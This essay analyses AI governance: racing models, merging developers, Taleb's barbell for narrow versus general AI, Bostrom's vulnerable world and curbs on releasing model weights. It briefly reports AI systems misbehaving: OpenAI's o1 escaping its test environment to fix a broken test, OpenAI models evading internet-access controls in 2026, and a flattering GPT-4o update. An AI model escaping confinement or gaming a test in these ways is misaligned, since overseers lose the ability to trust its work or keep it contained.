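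Buterin found one criticism of his first essay especially compelling: if superintelligent AI is only a few years away, people won't have built these defences by then. One of the two stopgaps he proposes in response is liability for damage, which could fall on an AI's users, the companies that deploy it and its developers. It could also fall on the owners of equipment that an AI hacks to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it.

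If that proves too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would authorize every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army.

Any one of the three bodies can stop all the chips by withholding its signature, which makes a deliberate halt easy and an accidental one fairly easy too. If each body independently fails to sign in 1 percent of weeks, the chips stop in about 3 percent of weeks, or one or two weeks a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce accidental stops to about one in 65 years, but a deliberate halt would then need two bodies to agree. Buterin concedes that both of his stopgaps have weaknesses, and expects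 that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. The case for d/acc therefore depends on defences arriving during a pause.

### National AI programmes

Governments have more practical reasons to want their own models. They fear losing access to foreign models, as happened in June 2026 when a US export order cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. Many also want models that work well in their own languages.

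Switzerland released an open-weight model called Apertus in September 2025. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built it and documented its training data. India's government approved an AI programme worth more than $1 billion in 2024, and a year later chose the company Sarvam to build a large model from scratch. In 2025, the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres.

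South Korea's programme comes closest to Taleb's idea of letting units fail. In August 2025, the government chose five teams to develop national models and planned to narrow the field through regular evaluations. It dropped two in January 2026, including one led by Naver, the country's largest internet company. Naver's team had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen models, which the government might have overlooked if it had wanted only a good model and not independence as well.

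These programmes do more to spread the supply of AI than control over it. A country with its own model can keep summarizing medical records if a foreign provider cuts it off, but a model well behind the best gives it little influence over how American and Chinese companies build theirs. Their independence is also often partial. The Swiss, for example, trained Apertus on Nvidia chips.

Spreading AI among states also does not spread control of it within each state. If 20 governments each had a capable model that obeyed only the head of government, no country would dominate the world through AI, but each leader could more easily dominate their own country. Each country would therefore need Davidson and colleagues' safeguards.

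### Why more competitors may mean less caution

If several developers or states expect a great advantage from finishing first, each has a reason to spend less time on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple mathematical model of this incentive in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A small µ means capability varies little, so taking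 fewer precautions makes a large difference to who wins.

The easiest case to solve is when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, and one team considers lowering its own s by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
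3. Cutting corners pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss. The teams stop when the two are equal, which happens at s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The table gives the result when µ is 1.

| Teams | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

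In this formula, safety depends only on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as safe as two with an enmity of 1. Building trust can therefore reduce risk as much as merging teams, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend both.

In the model, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only the weaker teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. If every team knows every other team's capability as well as its own, more teams always increase the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, the risk is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This complicates the advice to learn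 from one another's failures. Developers can reduce risk by publishing how an accident happened, but in this model publishing how close they are to winning makes their rivals less careful.

The percentages aren't forecasts, and the zero for a single team follows from the model's assumptions. A team in the model causes a disaster only by choosing to skimp on safety, and a team with no rivals has no reason to. A real one might misunderstand its own system, with no outsider able to point out the mistake, or build a safe AI and use it to seize power. The model also assumes that only one team can win and that there is no regulator. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026, each about two weeks or less, show that a company will sometimes give up time while its rivals keep working, but they were too short to show what it would do if a pause meant losing the race.

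### One Western project or several

Some people propose merging the leading Western developers into one project, which would end the race among them. Forethought's main reply is that the merged project might still race against China, and the merger could intensify that race. China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal the Western project's weights. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop at a dangerous moment.

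*Racing to the Precipice* can illustrate the reply. With five Western teams and one Chinese team, an enmity of 0.3 between all of them and a µ of 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − 1/(0.3 × 6), or 44 percent. If the Western teams merge, two teams remain, and the risk falls to zero if enmity stays the same. But if the merger raises enmity to 1, the risk becomes 50 percent, slightly higher than before. On these invented numbers, the merger increases the risk only if it raises enmity above 0.9, three times its original level.

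Combining Western computing power in a single project could widen the West's lead over China, giving the project time to slow down later, though bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might cancel this out. Rivalry among Western companies has some benefits, since it encourages them to examine each other's systems and to compete on safety where customers can judge it. Regulation could restrain the harmful kinds of rivalry. Even after a merger, teams inside the project might race each other.

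It is also unclear whether merging AI projects into one would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money and government help to protect them, but it would also be a more valuable target. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it might have more buildings and staff for spies to exploit. Forethought suspects that merging would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources to keep trying.

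Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. This conclusion depends heavily on the likelihood one assigns to AI escaping human control. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's, below 10 percent, and acknowledges that it hasn't quantified the trade-off. A reader who put the chance at 50 percent could accept nearly every step of the analysis and still favour a merger, provided it slowed the race.

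Forethought also thinks the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell models nearly as capable as its best. Alternatively, separate companies could keep competing but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

### Which tasks benefit from many hands

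These hybrid designs treat AI development as several tasks, some of which are much safer to spread than others. Auditing is probably the clearest case, because it takes only one auditor to find a secret loyalty, though auditors who use the same methods may all miss it. Auditors can do much of their work on the developer's premises, so adding more of them needn't put more copies of the model into circulation.

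Variety in standards is useful while people are still finding out which rules work. One state can require staged rollouts, another can rely on liability, and both can copy whatever does better. This fails when harm crosses borders, because a developer can move to the state with the laxest rules and still cause harm elsewhere. Common minimum rules are compatible with Taleb's preference for small units, since he and Treverton observe that the most resilient states of the past were city-states under empires that gave them some protection.

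Having many people involved also helps defence when it consists of measures such as air filters and repaired software. A clinic that installs filters protects its patients without giving anyone a new weapon. Searching for software flaws is less purely defensive, because attackers can use the same tools to find the same flaws.

The dispute is over who should train the strongest models, hold their weights and decide when to release them. It matters whether the parties act separately or need each other's consent. If five laboratories each have their own model, any one of them can release its model recklessly. Requiring all five to approve the release of a shared model is a stricter version of the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but it also makes a safe release easier to block. If each laboratory wrongly refuses 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, a safe model has a 41 percent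 chance of being blocked.

Governments could also spread control by building AGI together, an idea that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines. They would share control without each holding a copy of the system. But votes and vetoes restrain a project only while the people running it have to obey them. In its 2024 analysis, Forethought said it had seen no plan that came close to explaining what would stop a central project from ignoring such checks once it had enormous power.

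## The barbell: rapid use of narrow AI with restraint on general agents

Sharing control over AI doesn't settle which systems people should build. Under Taleb's barbell strategy, people would adopt narrow AI quickly where its failures can do only limited damage, hold back general agents whose failures might do unlimited damage, and avoid compromises between the two. The strategy comes from investing, where it is easier to see why it works and what it requires.

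### How the barbell limits losses

Suppose an investor keeps $90,000 in an insured bank account and spends $10,000 on risky bets. If the bets pay twenty times their cost, she ends up with $290,000. If they all fail, she still has $90,000, so she can't lose more than 10 percent even if she badly misjudged the odds.

She could instead put all $100,000 into a medium-risk fund. Suppose its yearly returns average zero, with an estimated standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 percent. If the returns follow a bell curve, the fund loses more than 30 percent about once in 740 years. If the standard deviation is really 15 percent, losses that large occur about once in 44 years. If the returns don't follow a bell curve, the risk could be higher still. Her worst case depends on estimates that may be wrong, which is Taleb's reason for avoiding medium-risk investments.

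The 10 percent limit covers only one round of bets. If she restores the 90/10 split every year and loses every bet, she has about 35 percent of her money left after ten years.

Losses on the risky part must also be limited to the amount staked. In the earlier oil example, the buyer of the option can lose only $1, but the seller loses $99 if oil rises to $110. An investor who keeps 90 percent in cash and sells options backed by the rest could therefore lose the cash too, even though her risky position may look as small as the buyer's at the start.

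### Fixing the worst loss first

Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, give the barbell a mathematical form. They observe that professional investors work under strict limits on large losses but know little else about future returns. They therefore fix the chance ε that the return falls to some bad level K or below, and the average return ν₋ when that happens, and assume as little as possible about everything else.

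To do this, they choose the probability distribution f with the greatest entropy, −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread. The limits on losses alone don't determine f, because one could always raise the entropy by spreading the probability over larger gains. So Geman and colleagues add another condition, such as a fixed average return.

For example, suppose K is a loss of 10 percent, the chance of losing at least that much is 5 percent, and the average loss in those cases is 15 percent. If returns follow a bell curve, these limits fix the average return at 9.7 percent and the standard deviation at 12 percent, so the chance of gaining more than 50 percent is only about 0.04 percent. Under the maximum-entropy distribution with the same limits and average return, that chance is 5.4 percent, even though losses of 10 percent or more are just as likely and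 just as large on average.

This shows only that the investor has no grounds for ruling out the large gains, not that they exist. Geman and colleagues largely built the barbell into their method by demanding control over losses and maximum uncertainty about the rest, though they say it emerges naturally. Their more useful point is that some limits hold whatever the probabilities are. A portfolio with 80 percent in a safe asset can't lose more than 20 percent under any model of returns. They also apply the limit to the whole portfolio instead of each holding. For AI, this means that the combined risk of a thousand systems may be unacceptable even if the risk of each one is acceptable.

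### What counts as a barbell in AI

In the AI version of the barbell, narrow systems are the risky side, and people can adopt them quickly because each failure does little harm. The cautious side is not building or releasing general agents whose worst possible failure nobody can estimate. The middle, which the strategy avoids, would be to release such agents with fairly good safeguards because the risk is estimated to be acceptable.

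The analogy to barbell investing is weaker than it looks because an AI system operates in the same world as everything people want to protect, while an investor's bank balance is safe from her bets. The buyer of an option has her losses limited by contract, but engineers and governments have to create and maintain any limit on the damage from an AI system. An AI failure may also hurt people who never agreed to the bet, whereas the investor risks her own money.

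Two newsletters apply the word "barbell" to personal planning around AI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Prepare for the Next 5 Years* recommends combining lasting skills, such as clear writing, with small bets on particular futures. Squishy Computer suggests a barbell for getting through an AI boom and bust. Four better-known policy proposals come close to combining rapid use of narrow AI with restraint on general agents, but they use other terms, so calling them barbells is an interpretation.

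### Four places to draw the line

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that people can have general abilities without building a general agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform tasks, including developing new services. Under a definition that Sotala (2020) posted on the Alignment Forum, a service delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would qualify, even though it would need to know a lot about history and engineering.

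Drexler offers this partly as a description of how AI develops and partly as advice. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he thought the description fitted quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. But limiting a service's time and resources doesn't limit the damage it can do, since it could design a virus in an hour on one computer. Drexler acknowledges that AI services could empower malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build.

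Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would restrict an AI system's agency but not its intelligence. They argue that most of the losses of control they fear require a system to have intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so removing any one of these would prevent them. Their Scientist AI, which Dung and Mai included among their seven safety techniques, would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to calculate probabilities. They restrict both goals and actions so that if one restriction fails, the other can still prevent a loss of control.

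Scientist AI would have two parts. One generates explanations of the available evidence, and the other averages their predictions, giving more weight to simple explanations that fit the evidence well. Suppose two explanations are equally good, and an action has a 40 percent chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. The average is 20 percent, so a rule that blocks anything above 1 percent would stop the action. A system that relied only on the second explanation would allow it. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI in this way to check other AI systems' actions. They note that researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, with much smaller models than the leading ones.

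Scientist AI isn't narrow, because it is meant to answer any question. Bengio and colleagues would also accept some narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, if their abilities were limited enough. But they warn that several narrow systems might collude.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. His *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes prohibiting systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with only one of these properties would face the fewest restrictions, and those with two would need more care. He would enforce this by limiting the computing power used to train and run AI, and would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, even if they had taken reasonable care.

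Aguirre doesn't claim that everything permitted is safe. *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human website, contrasts a chainsaw, which is dangerous but controllable, with a pet tiger. To the extent that a permitted system acts on its own, he wants a guarantee that limits what it can do, with a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. This is close to the barbell's requirement of a known worst case, although a low probability of failure doesn't cap the damage.

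The Future of Life Institute also organized the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which launched on October 22, 2025 (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Bloomberg, 2025) and had 71,390 signatures at its website's latest count. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do so safely and controllably. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. One signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, comes closest to a barbell. He wants people to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" for curing diseases but not autonomous machines smarter than humans.

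The table compares what each proposal restrains and how it would treat a narrow system that designs pathogens.

| Proposal | What it restrains | A narrow pathogen design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI services | Open-ended general agents | Counts as a service |
| Scientist AI | Systems with goals and the means to pursue them | Isn't an agent, but Bengio and colleagues want guardrails against misuse |
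| *Keep the Future Human* | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Lacks the full combination, but Aguirre wants strict limits on public release |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | AI better than all humans at most cognitive tasks | Not covered |

None of the four main dividing lines excludes the pathogen tool. Bengio and colleagues, like Aguirre, have to cover it with additional rules, because their dividing lines mainly address loss of control over AI, and this tool could cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what its user asked.

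### Whether tools stay tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues on economic and technical grounds that people who want the benefits of AI will keep turning tools into agents.

As AI gets faster, human approval takes up a growing share of the time a job takes, which creates an economic reason to remove it. Suppose an AI tool takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check it. Removing the check would save 10 percent of the time. If a better tool takes six minutes, the check takes up 91 percent of the total, and removing it would make the job eleven times as fast. The person may also stop improving the result much. In chess contests that paired people with programs, Gwern writes, human choices at first improved the play, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

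The technical reason is that a system often learns better if it can act. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, and surpassed people by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by only answering questions. So with enough training, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, but this argument doesn't show how much better it will be.

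Other writers suggest that a tool could become an agent without anyone intending it. According to *Tools want to become agents*, if someone asks a powerful planning tool for the best way to reach a goal, the best plan may be to put the tool in charge. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI extinction risk, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

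Developments so far mostly support Gwern. The leading companies now sell agents, and Anthropic lets its coding agent skip many requests for approval by default, which is the kind of change he predicted. But his technical reason is less worrying than it sounds, because many of the actions he lists are choices within a computation, such as which part of an image to examine or which examples to learn from. An AI that reads scans can make these choices without being able to do anything in the outside world.

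His economic reason is harder to answer. One reply is to replace the human check with a fast automated one, as Bengio and colleagues propose. They say the checking system must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which would be hard to achieve if developers put most of their effort into agents.

The other reply is to change the incentives by law. Suppose an agent earns a company $120 million and a tool earns it $100 million. The expected damage to other people is $50 million from the agent and $5 million from the tool. Without liability, the company chooses the agent. If it has to pay for the damage, the agent is worth $70 million and the tool $95 million, so the company chooses the tool. Liability works worst for the largest disasters, since no company can pay out more than it has. That may be why Aguirre combines liability with limits on computing power.

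Those limits would need regular revision. If developers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a limit left unchanged for five years would permit systems with abilities that required 32 times the limit when it was set. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents. His argument gives good reason to expect a voluntary barbell to fail, especially among competing developers, but not to expect an enforced one to fail.

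### Narrow systems with no limit on losses

Narrow systems can lose far more than their owners meant to risk. On August 1, 2012, a faulty program that only placed orders for shares lost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes and nearly destroyed the company. Gwern uses the case to show that a high-speed trading firm can't have many human checks and stay profitable. The case is also a failed barbell, because nothing limited the program's losses to what the firm could afford.

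A pathogen design tool is more dangerous because the pathogens it designs can multiply. A design that made a virus spread more easily could harm millions of people, even if the tool was cheap and its task narrow. Like selling the oil option, releasing such a tool usually brings a modest gain but can bring an enormous loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that even Scientist AI could help someone design a bioweapon.

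Defenders of narrow AI can reply that people could cap the loss with outside controls, such as restricting the tool to a few approved laboratories and requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. This might work, but the safety would then come mostly from these controls rather than from the tool's narrowness.

Useful tools may also speed up the development of dangerous agents. A coding assistant that helps a hospital fix its booking system can also help an AI company build its next model. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that when dangerous agents arrive, better tools will be ready for them to use. It rejects restricting agents while promoting tools, on the grounds that people will build agents anyway. It suggests speeding up research on agents and slowing work on planning tools, so that powerful agents appear before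 there are excellent tools for them to exploit.

That advice assumes that agents are inevitable and that early agents will be weak enough for people to learn from their failures safely. If either assumption is wrong, following the advice brings the danger sooner without any benefit. A more cautious response would be to set separate limits on using any tool to build general AI. These limits would be hard to enforce, because ordinary programming and AI research require many of the same skills.

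### What restraint could have cost mathematics

In 2026, general AI systems produced mathematical results that a strict version of the barbell might have prevented or delayed. In September, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, though mathematicians dispute who deserves credit for the method. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus.

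These results count against Drexler's claim that general agents offer no compelling value beyond what services can provide. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect a non-agentic system to speed up science without the risks of agents, but their 2025 proposal reported no comparable results. The general systems found these proofs, though a narrower theorem prover could perhaps have found some of them.

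AI work on mathematics is also unusually easy to make safe. A proof-checking program can verify each step, so people don't have to trust the agents that wrote the proof. If the agents have no internet access and can send out only the proof, even the worst failure would mostly waste computing time. Drexler could call this a bounded service even though the underlying model is general.

The limit holds only while the agents stay confined, and OpenAI's models got around the controls on their internet access twice in 2026. The same general model may also be able to hack computers or design pathogens, so anyone who steals it could gain those abilities as well as its mathematical skill. This favours allowing such work in well-secured facilities over banning it or releasing the models to everyone.

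Any serious restraint would still delay some benefits. *Engineering the future* concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". Aguirre replies that people can recover from a delay but not from ruin. Suppose the benefits of general agents would be the same every year for a thousand years. Waiting ten years would give up 1 percent of them, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of ruin by more than about one percentage point.

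This calculation gives no extra weight to people who would die during the ten years. Waiting also has to reduce the risk, for instance by allowing time to develop better methods of control. If nobody does that work, the world gives up ten years of benefits and then faces the same risk.

### Six uses sorted by their largest loss

Whether people can cap the loss from a system is a better guide than whether the system is narrow. The table applies this test to six uses of AI. The entries are judgements about typical uses and could change in a different setting.

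| Use | Type of system | Largest plausible loss | Is the loss capped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein structures | Narrow | Wasted research, or some help to a poisoner | Mostly, because researchers test the results |
| Reading medical scans | Narrow | The same missed diagnosis at many hospitals | Yes, if hospitals adopt it in stages and check results |
| Coding assistant | General, with a person approving changes | A serious fault in widely used software | Only if people can test and reverse its changes |
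| Autonomous AI research agent | General | Loss of control over a much stronger system | No known cap |
| Pathogen design tool | Narrow | A pandemic | No, unless access controls hold |
| Controlling a power grid | Narrow | A long blackout across a region | Only if separate equipment limits its actions |

Four of the six systems are narrow, but not all four suit rapid adoption. Protein prediction does, because laboratory tests usually catch a wrong structure before it can affect a patient. The pathogen tool calls for the same restraint as the autonomous research agent, because one bad outcome could spread worldwide and nobody could undo it.

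The limit has to cover total use because the same narrow model can do more harm when more people use it. If a fault makes a medical imaging model miss one extra tumour in 100, a hospital that sees 500 tumours a year misses five more. A thousand such hospitals miss 5,000 more a year. If only ten of them use the model for the first three months, and they find the fault in that time, the total is about 12.

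AI control of the power grid could fall on either side of the barbell. A system that only advises human operators, or that can adjust power stations only within a small range, can do limited damage as long as separate equipment disconnects overloaded lines. A system that can override that equipment across the whole network could black out a region with one mistake, and a blackout lasting weeks could kill many people. So grid operators can adopt the first kind fairly quickly, but should hold back the second even if it makes fewer mistakes on an average day.

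A coding assistant can also move from one side to the other without any change to the model. While a programmer reviews its work and can restore the previous version, most of its mistakes do little harm. If a company lets it install its own changes on every customer's computer at once, a mistake could do as much damage as the CrowdStrike update. If an AI developer gives the same assistant a research goal, a large computing budget and permission to train new models, the assistant becomes the autonomous research agent in the table.

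## Why the spread of dangerous AI capabilities could raise the risk of ruin

If a pathogen design tool is too dangerous to release to everyone, somebody has to decide who gets it. Taleb's preference for many small units doesn't help much here, because it assumes that each unit's failure stays small. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that some inventions become more dangerous as more people can use them.

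### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one by luck.

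Nuclear weapons are his main example. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. It turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Even if Szilard had kept quiet, other physicists would soon have found the same method, and if governments had banned glass, pieces of it would still have been everywhere.

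The vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
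- People and states have many different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. People might recover from that, so it isn't necessarily ruin. A stricter version of the hypothesis covers only extinction and permanent damage to humanity's future. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

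### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts possible black balls by who would cause the devastation and why.

| Type | What causes the devastation | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few malicious people, because mass destruction has become easy | Nuclear bombs made from glass and metal |
| 2a | Powerful actors, because they gain by using a destructive technology | Weapons that let whoever strikes first survive |
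| 2b | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight damage for a small gain | Global warming of 15 to 20°C |
| 0 | Responsible people who misjudge a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Bostrom connects AI mainly with Type 2a. He lists it among the technologies that might one day give an advantage to whoever strikes first. He also suggests that in a race to build superintelligence, the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and letting a less careful rival win.

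Bostrom's Type 1 is the most relevant to who should have dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives an AI example, though without using his label. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, despite having limited expertise. A similar group might kill far more if AI guided it step by step through designing, making and spreading a pathogen.

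Whether such a technology threatens civilization depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorists would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, civilization would probably last no more than a few years.

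### How the number of holders matters

When one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, safety is a weakest-link problem, and the any-one-failure formula used for the 50 laboratories also gives the chance that at least one holder of the capability will cause one. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. The table uses exactly one in a million and assumes that holders are a random sample of the population.

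| People with the capability | Chance of catastrophe if every attempt succeeds | If one attempt in 100 succeeds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Restricting the capability to 1,000 people greatly lowers the risk in either column. But the people who have it wouldn't be a random sample. Would-be attackers would seek it out, which makes open access riskier than the table suggests, while vetting could make a small group safer.

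Bostrom thinks that persuading half of the apocalyptic residual to change their minds would cut the risk by perhaps only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. If, for example, the number required is between one and a million, it might be equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold ranges (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on). With a million willing attackers, catastrophe would then be certain. Reducing them to 500,000 would prevent it only if the number required is between 500,000 and a million, which has a probability of log₁₀(2)/6, or about 5 percent.

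### Well-meaning people who act alone

Even people with good intentions can spread a dangerous capability too far. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, which many other people could have done but hadn't. He reportedly said that a few could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

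In the mathematical model, N agents all want what is best for everyone. An action has a true value V, which none of them knows. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, and each acts if their estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, one agent wrongly approves a harmful action with probability 1 − F(−V). At least one of the N agents does so with probability 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

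Suppose several laboratories each hold the same AI model, and releasing its weights would do one unit of net harm (V = −1). Their errors in estimating V are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each laboratory then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly deciding that release would be good.

| Laboratories | Chance of release if any one can act | Chance if a majority must agree |
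|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% |

The most optimistic laboratory in this example decides for all of them, even though none is biased or selfish. A majority vote does much better because one laboratory's large error can't decide the outcome. If all the laboratories relied on the same flawed safety test, adding more of them would matter less and voting would help less.

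People can lower the risk without a vote by being more cautious than they would be if deciding alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, two agents should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. A group can also agree to wait. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments combining DNA from different sources, and the pause lasted until a conference the following February produced guidelines.

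The main objection, made in the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, is that people who defied the majority, such as Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, have often done great good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, and that following it throughout history might not have made things better. They suggest that people may remember the successes of such defiance better than the failures, and that too much deference to authority may have offset the curse in the past.

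The LessWrong post makes an exception for weapons technology, but claims that altruists acting alone are only a minor factor there. Bostrom and colleagues give a counterexample from the late 1970s, when staff at the magazine *The Progressive* figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Four governments had apparently kept the secret until then. Developers who release model weights may be just as sincere about the value of openness. The historical record is therefore weak evidence for letting each developer decide alone whether to release a model, at least when the model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

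### Why nobody can recall released weights

A company that hosts a model can often undo a mistake, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't delete other people's copies, make them switch to a safer version, cut off a dangerous user or check what people are doing with the model. Safety training doesn't solve this, since fine-tuning can usually undo it.

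Hendrycks and colleagues compare releasing a model with dangerous capabilities to publishing instructions for making a bioweapon, which people could then exploit indefinitely. The danger might end, though, if the world developed a good enough defence. Until then, cheaper hardware would let more people run the model.

Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous ability that its tests missed. If it does, it causes 10 units of harm a month, and the developer finds out after three months. A company that hosts the model can then withdraw it, so the expected harm is 10 percent of 30 units, or 3. If the weights are public and the harm continues for five years until a defence is developed, the expected harm is 10 percent of 600 units, or 60.

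A developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them, even if the tests turn out to be wrong. Waiting six months to learn more keeps the option to release them later, so it may be worthwhile even when release looks slightly beneficial on average.

### A programme to prevent proliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI that could help make weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and small rogue states. They base their approach on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They propose three main barriers, covering chips, model weights and access to company-hosted models.

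One proposal is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that identify the recipient, and owners would have to report any resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm between visits that the chips were still there. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if smuggled into the wrong country.

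Controlling chips could limit who can build dangerous models because the computing power used to train a model strongly predicts its performance. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent on standard tests. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, and running a finished model takes far less than training one. Chip controls might stop a terrorist group from training its own model for some years, but they would be much less effective once the group could download one.

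Protecting the weights is therefore at least as important. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend stricter background checks, programmes to detect disloyal staff, and access only for employees who need it. They don't try to keep out the most capable states, because they argue that this could take years and would drive away many of the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They consider public release potentially far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use a bioweapon, so they want an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

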